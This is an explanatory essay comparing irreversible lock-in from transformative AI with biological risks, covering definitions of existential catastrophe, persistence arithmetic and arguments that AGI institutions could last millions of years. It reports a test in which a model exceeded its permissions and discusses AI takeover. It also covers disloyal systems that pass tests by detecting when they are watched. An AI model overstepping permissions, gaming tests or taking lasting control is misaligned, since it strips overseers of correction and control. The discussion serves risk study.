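# Irreversible lock-in from transformative AI compared with biological risks

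## Transformative AI and biological risks as threats to the long-term future

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Biological risks are risks from pandemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and from other organisms that spread by themselves. Researchers who study dangers to humanity's long-term future have discussed the two together since the early 2000s, and some of them now hold that AI is the greater threat. Their main reason is that a world that has lost control of AI, or locked in bad institutions, may never recover, whereas the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild.

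The dispute matters most to adherents of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) compares humanity's age of about two hundred thousand years with the hundreds of millions for which the Earth will remain habitable. For anyone who gives those years weight, a disaster that also destroys humanity's future is far worse than one that only kills many people. Those who give them no weight may still care how AI and biological risks compare, since either catastrophe could strike people now alive. Donors, researchers and governments also have to choose where to direct their next efforts among broad problems, known as cause areas.

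### What makes AI transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It could perform every function of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

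The definition of transformative AI does not require a machine to have feelings or to do everything a person can. A system that generated hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify even if it were useless at most other jobs. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effects. On a strict definition, AGI is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. According to METR's *AGI*, the usual definition is looser and requires only human-level performance across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical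 tasks. A system could meet either of these looser definitions and still fail the strict one, which also covers physical work and cost. The difference matters in practice because companies use the label too. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported the claim that the world was "now in the AGI era".

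MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution because its cognitive labour is growing so quickly. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This has little effect on overall research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once total AI labour rivals human labour, combined effort would grow much faster, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, while President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. The argument depends on AI being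 able to substitute for human researchers, and they concede that slow or expensive experiments would hold some fields back.

Power of this kind is dangerous if its holder has the wrong aims, and misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Small-scale misalignment can already be measured. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in the public product, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test and sells both models, so GPT-6 Astra's result is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. In the extreme case, which researchers call loss of control, AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to ASIS International, an association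 of security professionals, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes this hypothesised risk as a malfunction, along with false answers and faulty code.

Measured AI capability has risen quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that by early 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts on a set of hard science questions. In OpenAI's announcement of September 2026, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that GPT-6 Astra beat a human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI set that baseline itself, according to the same announcement, so the figure is less independent than Kamradt's affiliation suggests. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026), which took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence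 Index with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Anthropic's own results include 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional work, though the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE cautions that OpenAI chose the conditions of the comparison (*今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026). None of these scores can establish that AI is transformative, because that depends on its effects outside the tests.

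### Natural, accidental and deliberate biological risks

A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen that nobody designed starts to spread among people, often after passing from animals. An accidental one begins when a pathogen escapes, for instance from a research laboratory. A deliberate one begins when a state, group or individual releases a pathogen as a weapon. An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have modified or built, and its release can be accidental or deliberate.

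These origins call for different kinds of evidence. Humanity has a long record of surviving natural disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, takes this as some reason to think that nature will not wipe us out in the next century or two. But he cautions that the record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look back on it, and that travel, the food trade and city life may have made a global pandemic more likely than before. The record is of little use for assessing pathogens that people have yet to make. The risk from these depends on who has the means and motive, how well laboratories contain their work, and whether medicine keeps pace. Bostrom saw no guarantee that it would. Ord, in his chapter on future pandemics, worries that the necessary tools and knowledge are reaching more and more people.

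AI directly affects biological risk, so the two risks are less separate than a ranking suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new biological weapons among the dangers of rapid AI-driven research. AI companies already act on a version of this concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A pandemic that began with an AI system's help would belong to both categories, so anyone adding up probabilities has to decide where to count it.

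### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters need a more precise threshold, and a convenient one is the death of at least 10% of all people within five years, which today means more than 800 million. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or another permanent outcome. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what remains afterwards: a world without humans, a collapsed civilisation that cannot recover, or an intact civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

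A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe of unprecedented size, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A takeover by machines or by a small group of people might kill almost nobody and still be existential, provided it was permanent. Much of the case for putting AI first depends on permanence. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make it technically possible to hold a set of goals in place for millions of years.

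In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so extinction alone cannot make an event a catastrophe. "Humanity" also need not mean one biological species. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses, Ord explains that he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. This matters for AI in particular, because if machines replaced people and led lives of great value, it would be an open question whether humanity's potential had been wasted.

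Bostrom's original definition is close to Ord's. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by classifying risks according to scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserving the term for those that are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

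*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls the bar for existential catastrophe unnecessarily high and objects that it demotes violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class of event. Bostrom had anticipated part of the complaint, writing that to call a risk endurable is not to call it acceptable or minor. That answers the charge of callousness, but the choice of bar still affects the comparison between AI and biological risks. If most of the harm that pandemics are likely to do falls below the bar, a test that counts only existential catastrophe will favour AI as the greater threat before anyone considers probabilities.

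### How the two risks came to be ranked together

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, in rough order of likelihood. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far beyond human intellect with mistaken goals) fourth, a genetically engineered biological agent fifth, and natural disease ninth. Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion and claimed no precision for it. More importantly, superintelligence, unlike disease, also appears among the futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but realises only a small part of what was possible, either because the machine carries out faulty goals or because a small group controls it. This difference recurs in later debate about the two risks.

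The cosmologist Martin Rees asked in a 2003 book whether civilisation would survive the century. In 2013 Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value, which gave a reason to spend money on reducing these dangers. Open Philanthropy conducted what it calls a shallow investigation of AI as a possible cause area in 2015, and planned to make it a major priority the following year. Karnofsky then put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, while warning that confident forecasts were impossible.

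Ord's *The Precipice* came out in 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. Ord wrote that biotechnology and advanced AI might pose much greater risk in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change. The University of Oxford's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE* (2020) reports his overall estimate of about a one in six chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years.

The *Statement on AI Risk* is the best-known pairing of AI and biological risks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 for experts and public figures to sign. Its signatories call on the whole world to prioritise reducing the danger that AI will cause human extinction, "alongside other societal-scale risks" such as nuclear war and pandemics. The stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show worried experts how many others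 shared their concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as professors who study pandemics, but Meta's leaders had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The signatures show that concern about extinction had become mainstream in the field. The signatories did not necessarily think AI was worse than pandemics, because the statement places AI "alongside" them without ranking the risks or giving probabilities. It also mentions only extinction, although much of the case for prioritising AI risk rests on permanent outcomes that humanity would survive. TechTarget reported critics' view that society should instead deal with harms AI already causes, such as bias.

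### What a ranking has to answer

Bostrom measured the size of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, and added that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if our actions can change the odds. Ranking AI against biological risks therefore requires estimating how likely each is to cause a permanent catastrophe, how much would be lost, and how far extra effort can reduce the danger.

The likelier catastrophe is not necessarily the better one to spend money on preventing, though people often argue as if it were. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance and a biological one a 1% chance, and that each would destroy the same amount of value. If another hundred million dollars would cut the AI risk by 0.01 percentage points or the biological risk by 0.02, the money would do twice as much good if spent on the biological risk, even though the AI catastrophe is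 five times as likely. If the AI catastrophe would destroy more than twice as much value as the biological one, the money would do more good if spent on AI.

People who compare cause areas usually group such considerations under importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), tractability (how much of it additional work would solve) and neglectedness (how little work it already receives). Neglectedness matters because the first researchers and donors in a field can usually take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who come later.

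Ord estimated in 2020 that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). That estimate covers all the risks together, and attention to them was uneven. When the United Nations published an essay by Ord in its Human Development Report, he said in a Future of Humanity Institute notice that there was already a lot of engagement with individual risks, including nuclear and biological ones, but less with existential risk as a whole.

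## What makes a catastrophe irreversible

Nobody can wait long enough to confirm that a catastrophe is permanent, so any claim of permanence has to be about probabilities. Researchers disagree mainly about whose probabilities to use and what has to stay fixed for a catastrophe to count as permanent.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord describes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. They differ in which aspects of the future they make permanent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he illustrates collapse with a disaster that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment, so that the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever. His example of a dystopia is a totalitarian regime that rises to global power and enslaves people.

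Ord also considers dystopias that have no tyrant, including worlds that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to change, and worlds that people want because they fail to see how much better they could have done. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats a dystopia that people want as the clearest case of an existential catastrophe that is not a global one.

Ord would not count a new dark age as an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered. A catastrophe can still qualify under his definition if it leaves a remote chance of recovery, provided that very little of our potential remains.

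This concession makes "potential" hard to define. If it meant the best future still possible, no catastrophe could destroy it, because Greaves points out that humanity could in principle reappear even after extinction, through a freak quantum fluctuation. Her more realistic example is a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, but humanity's prospects are much worse. She concludes that potential has to mean something like expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability.

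Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a dictatorship nothing, and a takeover cuts the chance of a free future from 80% to 1%. Expected value falls from 80 to 1, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though escape remains possible. If the regime later makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which would be a second existential catastrophe under this definition.

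### Lock-in as a loss of uncertainty

Lock-in is a wider idea than existential catastrophe, because what becomes fixed can be good, bad or neither. Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. They apply the same test to the values of powerful actors. Before value lock-in, many different values might have prevailed. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely ever to leave it. Finnveden and colleagues count this as value lock-in only if it lasts for at least millions of years, though it can still end later, for instance if an alien civilisation arrives after a billion years.

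Extinction passes this test easily. It is uncertain today whether humans will exist in a million years, and after extinction it would be almost certain that they won't. Finnveden and colleagues also give an example in which nobody's values become fixed. If many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, global coordination could become permanently infeasible.

The definition needs a standard for "uncertainty". Finnveden and colleagues use what they call a pseudo-objective probability, the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random. If the standard were ordinary people's beliefs, effective propaganda could lock in the future just by making everyone sure of it. Under a standard based on what follows from the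 laws of physics, the future might never have been open at all. With the observer as the standard, being 50% confident that an institution is very stable means thinking there is an even chance that this observer would expect it to last.

Greaves's thought experiment "Secret lock-in" illustrates the difference. An AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever remove it. A resistance movement forms and keeps hoping. On the rebels' evidence, the future is still open, but the hyper-informed observer would have known from the day of the takeover that it was not. If the rebels later learn the truth, they discover a catastrophe that has already happened. Greaves leans towards using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. She still concludes that the discovery is not a new catastrophe, because she asks what an event would cause rather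 than what it would reveal.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires them to specify who has which options, and because an AI system built to disfavour a change might be able to make it but never do so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can shape the far future, raises the same problem for human rulers who could change their views and reform society but never will. A definition that requires escape to be impossible would miss this case, which Forethought considers central.

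Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, ties lock-in to a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI is the singleton and its values stay stable, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. This is easier to apply than the broader definition Riedel later co-wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, since it depends only on who is in charge and whether their values change. But it leaves out extinction, after which nobody is in charge, and the scattered space settlers, who have no common authority.

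*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In its model of *N* agents, λ₁ and λ₂ represent how much humans and AI trust each other. In simulations, the group's beliefs converged on the truth when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, but all 15 runs converged on a false belief when it was 1.1. The model shows how mutual deference could entrench an error, but many false beliefs would not narrow a society's long-term future.

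### Severity, path dependence and slow change

A catastrophe can be as severe as extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century. They live in torment and die without descendants, and life then returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value equals that of extinction, yet the world after 2200 is no worse than it would have been. She suggests that the definition of existential catastrophe could also require permanence, if one wants to exclude such cases.

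Path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones, is far more common than lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "path dependence" to explain how past events shape later ones, and reserves "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. One of its examples is the expensive, long-lived infrastructure behind AI. An energy planner can reasonably call this lock-in, but it hardly qualifies on a scale of millions of years, because data centres and power stations wear out within decades and somebody then has to decide what to build next.

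Forethought doubts that there is a bright line between lock-in and path dependence, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". It prefers the concept of persistent path dependence, which requires an effect that could easily not have occurred, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably changes the value of the future. Whether the United States or China dominates the world after the creation of superintelligence might qualify, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically.

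The speed of change is a poor guide to whether people can still undo it. A society that alters its laws a little each century may seem unchanging to its inhabitants even though its distant future is still undecided. Lock-in can also happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe rulers who secure their position for a few decades, then for a few hundred years, adding stability as they go. The resulting values could be highly stable even if nobody could say when lock-in happened.

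### Six test cases

A plague that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people, roughly the world population of the mid-1970s. If the survivors rebuilt, the plague would be neither an existential catastrophe nor a lock-in, though it might still reduce humanity's prospects a little. If the plague raised the chance of permanent collapse by five percentage points, it would destroy roughly a twentieth of the future's expected value. That is an enormous loss, but hardly the "large fraction" that Cotton-Barratt and Ord require for an existential catastrophe.

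A collapse that lasted ten thousand years, about as long as farming has existed, would fall below Ord's bar, even though people born in the middle of it would have good reason to think it permanent. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, and ten thousand years is 1% of that. The civilisation that eventually emerged might have quite different values from ours, but the collapse would not have locked them in, because no one could say in advance what they would be.

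Whether a world dictatorship that falls after two centuries counts as irreversible depends on the definition. In hindsight, nothing permanent happened. But if the regime had only a 1% chance of falling, its rise was an existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. Its fall was then what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value. If the regime was brittle all along, the hyper-informed observer would have expected it to fall, so there was never any lock-in, however hopeless its subjects felt. Finnveden and colleagues' definition depends on probabilities at the time, but their minimum of millions of years depends on what happens later, so the two are hard to reconcile when a regime falls against the odds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also consider an inescapable regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops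 agriculture and kills everyone. They date the existential catastrophe to the takeover, because the future was already lost before the eruption.

Suppose an AI system takes over and its goals later drift. This is not lock-in by Riedel's definition, because the system's values are unstable, and it is value lock-in in Finnveden and colleagues' sense only if the drift stays within a narrow range. But humans may still be locked out of power, if no likely drift would lead the system to hand power back. For them, the takeover would be as irreversible as one by a system with fixed goals. An argument that AI takeover is permanent therefore doesn't have to show that AI values never change, only that the changes are unlikely to restore what humanity lost.

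A permanent ban on a dangerous weapon is also a form of lock-in, and it may be a very good one. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might want to rule out forever any weapon powerful enough to cause the collapse of civilisation, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking hold. They see more promise in institutions that allow change only through a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. However, an institution able to enforce one ban for a million years might need much the same machinery as one that enforces an ideology.

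Finally, humans might die out and another intelligent species might evolve. Forethought puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if most other mammals survived, because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. This is one writer's guess, and ours is the only known technological species. If it is right, human extinction would be irreversible, but the loss of civilisation probably would not be. Whether the extinction would then count as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom's refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the new species. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord extends "humanity" to new moral agents that we give rise to, which would not obviously include a species that evolved without our help. Greaves, however, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent.

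### The arithmetic of persistence

It is possible to calculate how reliable an arrangement must be to last for a million years. If its chance of failing is the same every year, *p*, then its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. For an even chance of surviving a million years,

(1 − *p*)^1,000,000 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007.

For a locked-in arrangement to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of failure can be no higher than about 0.00007%, or one in 1.4 million. Similarly, for an even chance that the survivors of a collapse remain without civilisation for that long, their chance of starting to recover in any given year must be equally small.

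No state has come close to lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century, and Nazi Germany, whose "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, though two conquered states are not a fair sample. A state with an even chance of lasting a century has an annual failure risk of about 0.7%, which is ten thousand times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.1%, and its chance of lasting a million is less than 1 in 10^3000. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, religious practices and political institutions can survive for centuries, partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But even an institution with an even chance of lasting two thousand years has an annual risk about 500 times too high. Anyone who expects AI to make million-year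 stability possible must therefore explain how it would remove nearly all the usual causes of failure.

The risk does not have to be that low from the start. Forethought imagines a world government that can hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 96% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, is 0.96^17, or about 50%. In the first decade its annual risk of falling is about 0.4%, the same as for a state with an even chance of lasting 170 years, so it would at first look no more durable than many governments that have fallen. By the last period the annual risk is about 0.000006%.

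A 50% chance that a regime lasts a million years can also reflect uncertainty about what kind of regime it is. If a new regime is equally likely to be almost perfectly stable or to be an ordinary one with a 0.7% annual risk of losing power, its chance of lasting a million years is again close to 50%, although neither kind has an annual risk of 0.00007%. If the regime is still in power after 500 years, the odds that it is the stable kind rise from even to about 32 to 1.

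## Whether AI could keep a society fixed for millions of years

To last millions of years, a society would need an annual risk of failure far below that of any past state. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make this technically feasible. They claim that people could preserve detailed specifications of values without losing any information and, with enough investment, build AGI-based institutions to pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

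The AGI they have in mind need not be more intelligent than humans. They don't claim that stability would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, because systems with the right properties might take longer to develop. They also don't claim that anyone will build such an institution, and perhaps almost nobody would want to create one whose goal its founders could never change.

States have been unstable because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Japan, for instance, had almost given up guns during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If AGI could remove these causes, the short lives of past states would be weak evidence about how long future ones could last.

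### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves people's values more accurately than word of mouth, but it leaves a lot out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented since. An AGI could answer such questions if an institution's founders had first discussed with it how to apply their principles in a great many cases. Whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer, could instead keep the founders themselves available. Either method would work for very different values, such as a commitment to democratic decisions, reverence for a religion, or obedience to whatever a certain group would have wanted.

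Small hardware errors would still occur, but a computer can correct them by keeping several copies of each bit and restoring any that differ from the majority. In an online discussion of the argument, Finnveden estimated how many copies it would take to keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. From a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, he put the chance that a given bit flips at 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a day, and he supposed that the computer compares the copies once a day. With five copies, an error becomes permanent only if at least three flip on the same day. The chance of that is about

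10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² per bit per day.

With five copies, the chance of even one permanent error in a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) over a billion years (3.65 × 10¹¹ days) is about 0.01%. With three copies, the first permanent error would typically appear after about 500 years.

A fire or an earthquake could destroy all five copies at once, so Finnveden would keep five copies at each of five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and somebody replaces it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the five sites never all fail together in a billion years. An institution that kept 25 copies of all its data might lose out to less cautious rivals, but Finnveden replies that it would need to protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He accepts that an institution that cared less about the distant future might not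 think even this worthwhile.

His figures depend on failures being independent and on a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. A world war could violate both conditions. This is still the least disputed step. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts it and contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's, whose personality, health and competence changed with each succession. It also notes that nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction argument since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made it, so the step may be little disputed partly because few people have examined it.

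The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that software is already immortal, yet it "consistently rots" and its values often change. Error correction can keep a program identical for a billion years, but it can't keep the program useful as the world changes, because something has to apply the stored values to new circumstances.

### Finding loyal staff

Institutions today have to rely on people, who also want things like survival and status and may join a coup. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that replaces these people with AGI systems that share its goal. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to avoid building misaligned AI. Nobody has solved it yet, but they expect that people could with enough time and effort. Engineers could design systems to pursue a single goal more wholeheartedly than humans do, test them in simulated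 crises, and perhaps read their thoughts directly.

Finnveden and colleagues also think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, so it could use slow and expensive methods that a company in a race could not. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly. Founders might prefer a system that mostly shared their values and never had to hand over power to a long line of human successors who each changed something. Copying the founders' brains would transfer their goals in great detail, but each copy would care about its own happiness, which could bring the copies into conflict.

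Finnveden and colleagues argue that it is consistent to worry both that people will fail to align AI and that they will use aligned AI to fix society in place. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, they say, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics is unlikely to continue in either case. They do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after such a takeover. Anyone who uses their argument to show that an AI takeover would be permanent must therefore also assume that the misaligned systems could align their own copies and successors.

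### Preventing drift

To act competently, an AGI has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. If it kept its goals in a separate component, like a file, the institution could protect that component. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, so new experiences can alter them. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values separate. He adds that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly.

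Finnveden and colleagues accept that AGI may resemble humans in this respect. Their institution is meant to stay faithful even if individual systems sometimes change their goals, so Hanson's doubts about separate values weaken their argument less than they might seem to. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know. William MacAskill, in his essay on persistent path dependence for Forethought, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution would often reset systems that did routine work to a well-tested state. A system doing research needs long experience, so copies with less exposure to the subject would supervise it, approve each new design and retest its motives.

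Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such an input appears, and inspecting its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is in a test. Nobody can yet do this kind of inspection reliably.

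Random drift is easier to control, because copies can vote. Suppose that 101 copies judge a decision and each has, independently, a 10% chance of having drifted. About ten will vote wrongly on average, but a wrong majority needs at least 51. Its probability is

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(101 − k) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 101. If the institution held such a vote every second for a billion years, its chance of ever getting a wrong majority would be less than one in 25 million.

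This works only if the institution resets the copies between votes. If they instead kept running, and each copy that was still faithful had a 10% chance of drifting in each period, then after seven periods the chance that any given copy had drifted would be 52%. The chance of a wrong majority would be about two in three.

Voting also gives no protection against a shared cause of drift. If 1% of decisions involve an argument that misleads every copy in the same way, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1%, and adding a thousand copies would not reduce it. Even very rare shared failures become likely over long periods. If the institution held one critical vote a year and a shared failure corrupted one vote in a million on average, it would have a 37% chance of getting through a million years without such a failure.

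Identical copies are especially likely to share weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues would give them different summaries of the situation, with the evidence in a different order, and let them debate. This would expose judgments that depend on presentation, but perhaps not a reasoning flaw that all the copies share. For example, the AI systems of a civilisation that wants to maximise pleasure might find a convincing argument for a new method that would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument convinces them only because of a flaw they all share, they could vote unanimously for something the civilisation's founders never wanted.

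A very cautious institution could refuse to consider dangerous arguments. It could halt philosophy and, in the extreme case, all technological and social change, so that its systems never faced an unfamiliar dilemma. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. A partial ban would be harder to design because the institution would have to recognise dangerous reasoning without engaging in it, and because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely.

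Frequent resets might also end lock-in. Formation Research proposes building AI systems that restart or lose their memory at regular intervals, or adding random noise to their internal settings, so that no system could hold a society in place forever. It acknowledges that noise would make systems less capable, and that a system able to modify its own design could remove the restarts. Resets can also preserve lock-in, as in the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which uses them to maintain its original values. A restart would weaken such an institution only if the system lost its power as a result or returned to a state from before it acquired a bad goal.

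This design relies on judges, supervisors and testers, so it depends on how they work together as well as on the loyalty of each. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticizes the literature on the long-term future, including Finnveden and colleagues' work, for giving too little attention to institutional dynamics. Finnveden and colleagues do consider some of these dynamics. For example, a single central interpreter of the goal could fail, so they suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts. But their evidence that such a system would hold together for a million years is mostly that human institutions manage surprisingly well with much less loyal staff.

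Moral convergence would also undermine the argument. If careful reflection reliably discovers moral truths, institutions that began with very different values might all end up acting alike. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it would then be impossible to stabilise many different value systems in institutions that took philosophy seriously. It would still be possible in institutions that refused to reflect. Convergence therefore offers little protection against a dogmatic regime, which has the strongest motive to avoid reflection.

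### Surviving disasters and suppressing rivals

Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving natural disasters for about 700,000 years. An institution run by machines should do better. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until it cleared. Disease could not infect the machines, and since they would not need people, the institution would survive even a pandemic that killed everyone.

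Computer viruses are the closest equivalent to disease. Digital error correction would stop them from evolving through random copying mistakes, the way biological viruses do, but a person could still write one. On security, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about whether a single hack could cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

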